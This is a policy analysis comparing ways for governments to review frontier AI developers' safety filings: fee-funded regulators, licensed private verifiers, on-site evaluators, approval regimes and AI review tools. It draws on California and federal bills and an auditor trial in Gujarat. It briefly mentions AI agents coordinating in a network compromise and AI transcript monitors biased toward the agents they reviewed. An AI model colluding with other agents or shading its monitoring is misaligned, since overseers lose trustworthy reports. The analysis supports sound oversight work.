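Whether reporting is worth its cost depends on how much risk it removes. Suppose it costs eight developers $5 million a year each, or $40 million in total. If it helps prevent a disaster that would cause $1 billion in damage, SB 53's property-damage threshold for a catastrophic risk, it must cut the disaster's yearly probability by four percentage points to pay for itself. For a $100 billion disaster, a cut of 0.04 points is enough. Reports that change nobody's decisions would not be worth their cost in either case. Opponents who call reporting a waste are therefore relying on the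 argument that it produces only paperwork, and hiring someone to check the reports would answer much of their objection.

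## Ways to add review capacity, and the problems of each

To get developers' reports checked, a government can hire more experts and charge the developers for them. It can also approve private companies to do the checking, place evaluators inside developers' offices, make developers wait for permission, or give reviewers AI tools to speed up their work. Most of these ideas appear in proposals from 2026, but very little of this is law.

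### What is law and what is not

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two California laws on outside checks, as CIO Dive reported. SB 813 concerns independent verification organizations, private bodies that the state designates as experts in assessing the risks of AI models. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write the criteria, and developers do not have to hire a verification organization.

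AB 1405 sets up a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law. According to CalMatters' bill digest, auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and the state can remove violators from the registry.

After the summer's break-ins, Newsom shortened the timetable. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September, sets deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the verifier criteria and 1 December 2027 for the registry. Newsom also asked the agency whether large developers should be required to host verifiers on site, have their filings independently verified, and build a "kill switch" for their models.

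The agency replied in November with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. According to the Governor of California, the report recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. These recommendations are not yet binding. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them, so a law passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028.

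Several other plans are also only proposals. Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act is a federal bill drafted in July 2026. *Guardrails for growth*, by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, recommends new British powers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

### A larger regulator, paid for by developers

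The most direct remedy is to hire more people who can test models and judge arguments. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a US advocacy group, wants the federal government to examine every covered developer itself from the start. Examiners would check both whether a company's framework is adequate and whether the company follows it. Private verifiers could help later, but only the government could impose binding consequences.

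This would add expertise and staff time, and fees could cover the cost. Sixteen reviewers would cost $4.9 million a year, or $618,000 for each of eight developers. That is the same amount California proposed to spend on its whole office for SB 53, and about 0.12% of yearly revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million.

The fees in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover only a register of developers, unlike the charges in New York and Illinois. Congress would therefore have to fund reviews from another source.

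Fees can increase review capacity, as they did in American drug regulation. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies for reviewing new drugs, and in return the agency committed to meeting deadlines. The agency hired many more reviewers, and typical approval times fell from about two years to about one.

Critics worry that a regulator will come to serve the companies that pay it. A compulsory fee avoids the crudest version of this problem, because a developer cannot withhold it or take its business to a more lenient regulator. But Congress renews the drug fees every five years, after talks between the agency and the industry. The fees also come with review deadlines, and in 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, though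 the agency disputed their data. An AI regulator could reduce the risk of rushed reviews by collecting the fee without promising to finish by a set date.

The Commons committee says the British government cannot manage AI safety unless it can assemble people with the right skills. Fees help a regulator do that only if the law also lets it pay above ordinary public pay scales, as Congress allowed for some offshore specialists after Deepwater Horizon.

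New staff also need an employer that is hard to pressure. An early version of SB 813, described in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), would have created a state AI Standards and Safety Commission. The final version dropped the commission and gives the work to an agency that answers to the governor. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) examined a separate ballot proposal for an independent commission with authority to regulate frontier companies. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates AI regulation, so it is unclear where new reviewers would work.

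### Approved private verifiers

Private companies can recruit faster than governments and pay more. Fathom, the organisation behind SB 813, promotes verifiers for complex, fast-moving technology like AI. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, one of Fathom's leaders describes verification as an "independent crash test" of the product, rather than an audit of whether a company kept its promises.

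The FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed version. It would work like this:

1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security licenses verifiers, after finding that each is independent of the AI industry and has adequate methods.
2. Every developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years hires one.
3. The verifier gets access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and must describe any material limits on that access in its report.
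4. At least every six months, it reports on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, including for models used only internally.
5. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether that is enough.
6. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model's development or use.

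The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. This would improve on METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic, which the company could have vetoed. A developer that refused access would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

The bill's standard for "acceptable" risk is less convincing, because a verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Larkfield's verifier could measure how well Heron breaks into networks, but it is not specially qualified to decide how much danger to hospitals the public should accept in exchange for cheaper software. The Commons committee thinks such decisions must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. Fathom also wants government to define acceptable risk; verifiers would then decide only the technical question of whether a model meets the standard.

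Verifiers would also have a reason to report too many weaknesses. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The licence is the main thing verifiers have to lose, because the bill protects them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Their safest course is to list every conceivable weakness, and a regulator with few staff could not tell which of two hundred warnings mattered.

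Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because no objective standards exist for judging an auditor's quality. She is right about the standards, but the state can write criteria and test them on willing companies before it requires anyone to hire a verifier. SB 813 allows roughly this. An analyst quoted by MLex (2026) expects the two laws to lead to further auditing requirements.

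A more serious problem is that developers would choose and pay their verifiers. SB 813 allows the company under assessment to pay its verifier market rates, and the FRONTIER Act and Illinois's audit law leave the hiring to the developer.

### A trial of auditors in Gujarat

The researchers who studied more frequent inspections in Gujarat also tested what happens there when companies can no longer choose their auditors. Many industrial plants in the state had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the environmental regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year trial with 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For a randomly chosen group of the others, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

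- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but in the repeat measurements, 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That is modest compared with the differences between plants, but the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

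Some auditing firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the main problem was the terms they worked under, not a shortage of honest auditors. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show which one mattered most.

SB 813's main financial safeguard, a ban on payments that depend on the result, would probably have done little in Gujarat. A plant there didn't need to write such a condition into a contract because it could hire a more lenient auditor the following year.

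### What carries over to a small market

California could copy two of the four changes without much difficulty. It could charge developers a fee, pay verifiers from the fund and assign a verifier to each developer. The assignment need not be purely random, since the state would have to exclude verifiers with a conflict of interest.

Repeat checks would work for some findings. A second team can run the same hacking exercises on Heron and compare the scores, or check whether the logs contain 60 attempts. Repeating a fifth of 48 yearly reviews in full, at 533 hours each, would take about three full-time reviewers. In Gujarat, an engineer could show that a reading was wrong because there were legal limits and standard instruments. But two honest experts may disagree about whether Heron's exercises resemble a real hospital network, and a bonus for accuracy would then reward verifiers for guessing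 what the second expert thinks. The state should therefore pay accuracy bonuses only for findings that can be checked against facts.

The small number of verifiers is harder to deal with. Suppose three verifiers serve eight developers. If developers choose their verifiers, a verifier with two or three clients risks a third or more of its income whenever it writes a critical report. Central assignment removes that threat, but a state that disqualified a careless verifier would lose a third of its review capacity. American prosecutors faced a similar choice with accounting firms. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large firms remained, and in 2005 prosecutors settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it. It was widely thought that they did so partly because they feared losing another firm.

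People in a small field also expect to move between its employers. A ban on job talks during an audit, like the one described in AB 1405's digest, still allows an evaluator to join the developer soon afterwards. Banning evaluators from joining the developer for two years after an audit would protect independence better but might deter some of the few people able to do the work.

The last difference is that AI evaluations expose more trade secrets. Measuring a factory's smoke reveals few, but an evaluator who examines both OpenAI and Anthropic learns things that each company would like to know about the other. Random assignment would spread those secrets across more evaluators. Keeping one team with a developer for two or three years would limit the exposure but make the team somewhat less independent.

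The FRONTIER Act would at least show whether a real market for verification was forming. It would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many verifiers exist, how much work they can take on and how independent they are.

### Evaluators inside the company

The main benefit of having evaluators work at the developer's offices is that they see much more than they would from finished documents. Evaluators who already know the systems also save time. Amodei has proposed putting evaluators inside labs, and Newsom asked his officials to consider requiring designated verifiers on site.

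OpenAI resumed hacking tests two days after it found the compromise of 5 July. An on-site evaluator might have caught the problem by asking, before the tests resumed, how the agents had coordinated. METR asked that kind of question only after the attack on Hugging Face. The evaluator would still have needed direct access to someone with the power to keep the tests switched off.

Nuclear power has the longest experience with this arrangement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors, who remain federal employees, at every operating power plant. It limits how long each may stay so that they don't come to see problems as the plant's managers do. Even so, acid ate a large hole almost through the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio while resident inspectors worked there, and nobody found it until March 2002. The inspectors had access, but deposits covered the hole and they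 did not insist on seeing what lay beneath.

Inspectors who work on site alongside the engineers may also come to trust them too much. Rotating the inspectors and having an outside body employ them reduce this danger, but on-site private verifiers would be more exposed to it than federal inspectors if the developer paid them. Developers worry about leaks. They could restrict what information evaluators take away, as the FRONTIER Act would allow, provided the evaluators reported any restriction that affected their work.

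Two evaluators at each of eight developers would make 16 people, about as many as the central team costed above. They could not replace that team, because someone outside the companies has to read their reports, and evaluators based at Larkfield, for example, can't easily tell whether its safeguards are weaker than its rivals'.

### Approval before training or release

An approval regime mainly gives reviewers more power. A developer has to wait until they accept its argument, so it has a strong reason to answer their questions quickly. The Future of Life Institute (2024) proposed this kind of licensing, in which auditors could prohibit a release and the developer would have to prove that its model was suitable.

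More recent plans differ on who could stop a model's deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposed federal framework cannot block deployment. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for mandatory vetting before release but would not give government a standing veto. The FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend a model, but only after officials explained in writing why the risk was imminent. Under a true approval regime, the developer would have to make its case before release, and the model would stay unreleased if the evidence was unclear. The Commons committee lists the absence of safety evidence before release and the lack of a power to stop deployment among the gaps in British law.

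Amodei's plan would let the government block risky training, and it includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. That is long enough for a serious review, since four reviewers working on it full-time could finish a 533-hour review in about a month, leaving time for questions and repairs.

Approval before training is harder to do well because the model cannot be tested yet. A reviewer would have to rely on forecasts from smaller models and on evidence about the company's security and containment. But a regime that required approval only before release would not have covered the internal prototype that drove the attack on Hugging Face.

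Developers' strongest complaint is delay. How long they wait depends heavily on how much spare capacity the regulator has. Suppose filings arrive at random, 48 a year on average, and the office works through them one at a time, with review times that vary in the way simple queueing models assume. If it can complete μ reviews a year, the average time from filing to decision is

1 ÷ (μ − 48) years

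At 400 hours per review, 12 reviewers are enough on paper for 48 filings a year, but the queue would keep growing. Thirteen reviewers can complete 52 a year, and the average filing takes a quarter of a year. Fifteen can complete 60, and the average drops to one month. The two extra reviewers would cost each of the eight developers about $77,000 a year. This is a small cost for a company that takes in $55 million a day, so an approval regime gives developers a reason to support a well-staffed regulator.

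David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase usually means that a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. One form would be a rule that only large developers can afford to follow. A threshold like the FRONTIER Act's, which exempts companies with less than $5 billion in revenue from hiring a verifier, addresses much of that concern. Leading companies might also shape the standards to suit their own methods. SB 813 requires its working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, who know the most about the tests. The groups must also include AI safety experts, but the law doesn't set their share of the seats. A plan supported by Anthropic's chief executive deserves a close reading, but his support is a poor reason to reject it.

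Approval makes most sense where a mistake is hard to undo. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, and the Commons committee treats such releases as a separate gap that needs stronger safeguards. But the committee also notes that Chinese developers produce many open-weight models, and a British or Californian regulator could not make those developers wait for approval.

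### AI tools for reviewers

AI tools can save reviewers time by comparing each factual statement in a model report with the test logs, finding promises that a developer has dropped since its last framework, or suggesting reasons to doubt an argument. This is harder because developers arrange their documents very differently. The FRONTIER Act would require transparency reports to be machine-readable so that others can check their claims more easily.

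Suppose Larkfield's filings contain 2,000 factual claims, of which 20 are wrong. Checking them all by hand, at half an hour each, would take 1,000 hours. Now suppose a tool catches 85% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. It would flag 17 real errors and 99 true claims. A reviewer could check all 116 in 58 hours instead of 1,000, but would miss the three errors the tool didn't flag.

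A regulator would have to measure that 85% itself. It could insert known errors into old filings and count how many the tool found. If the tool found 34 out of 40, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%, so the regulator would need more planted errors for a firm estimate. It would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed tools, because developers will learn what a tool tends to miss.

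The best AI review tools come from the companies under review. A model might share blind spots with the developer's own models, and a regulator that used one company's model to read a rival's confidential filing would have to keep the text from the first company. Using tools from several developers, on servers that the regulator controls, reduces both problems. People also need to check a sample of what a tool marks as harmless, since the AI agents that read transcripts for METR tended to be biased toward the agents they were studying.

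A regulator should also pay for its own model access, unlike METR, which relied on about $400,000 worth of access from OpenAI. A tool cannot compare a claim with a log that the developer has not handed over, so California's Office of Emergency Services would gain little from such a tool under its present powers.

### How they compare, and what could work by the end of 2027

The costs in the table use the earlier assumptions of eight developers and $309,000 per post.

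| Option | What it mainly adds | Yearly cost | Independence | Access to secret information | Working by December 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fee-funded regulator** | Expertise and time | $4.9 million for 16 reviewers | Good, if companies cannot bargain over the fee | Good, with legal powers; staff can also see classified material | Partly, in New York, Illinois and the EU |
| **Private verifiers** | Expertise and time | Similar hours, plus profit and the cost of oversight | Weak if developers choose them, better if the state does | Depends on the contract or law; few may have security clearance | Voluntary use only in California |
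| **Evaluators on site** | Access | $4.9 million for two at each developer | At risk without rotation and an outside employer | Best for company secrets | Yes, with companies that agree |
| **Approval** | Power | The cost of reviewers, plus delayed sales | Depends on who decides | Strong, because the developer needs an answer | Unlikely |
| **AI tools** | Time | $400,000 for one large investigation | Doubtful if the developer under review supplies the tool | None of their own | Yes, where reviewers already have the records |

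Third Way wants evaluators always to consult agencies that hold classified information. A private verifier can do this only if its staff have clearance, which takes time to obtain.

A review scheme that is slow to start would miss several model releases. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. At that rate, it would release about five more versions before a California law passed in 2027 could take effect. The FRONTIER Act would take longer. If it came into force on 1 January 2027, the government would have until the end of June to write the licensing rules. Developers would then have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the first suitable licence was issued. The first assessment might come in the second half of 2028.

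New York and Illinois can move sooner, because their laws take effect in January 2027 and already make developers share the cost. The EU's AI Office has the legal powers it needs, so more staff and better tools would help it immediately. Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. Once the criteria appear in May, California could begin without waiting for a new law by inviting developers to accept verifiers that the state chooses and pays.

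Any scheme with reports on a fixed schedule needs a way to handle models released between reports. A verifier that reported only every six months might have to judge two or three of Anthropic's releases at once, after customers had been using some of them for months. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring a supplementary report within seven days if the verifier decides that a new capability has invalidated its last assessment. But the verifier first has to notice the change, which is much easier for someone who was on site when the developer tested the new model.
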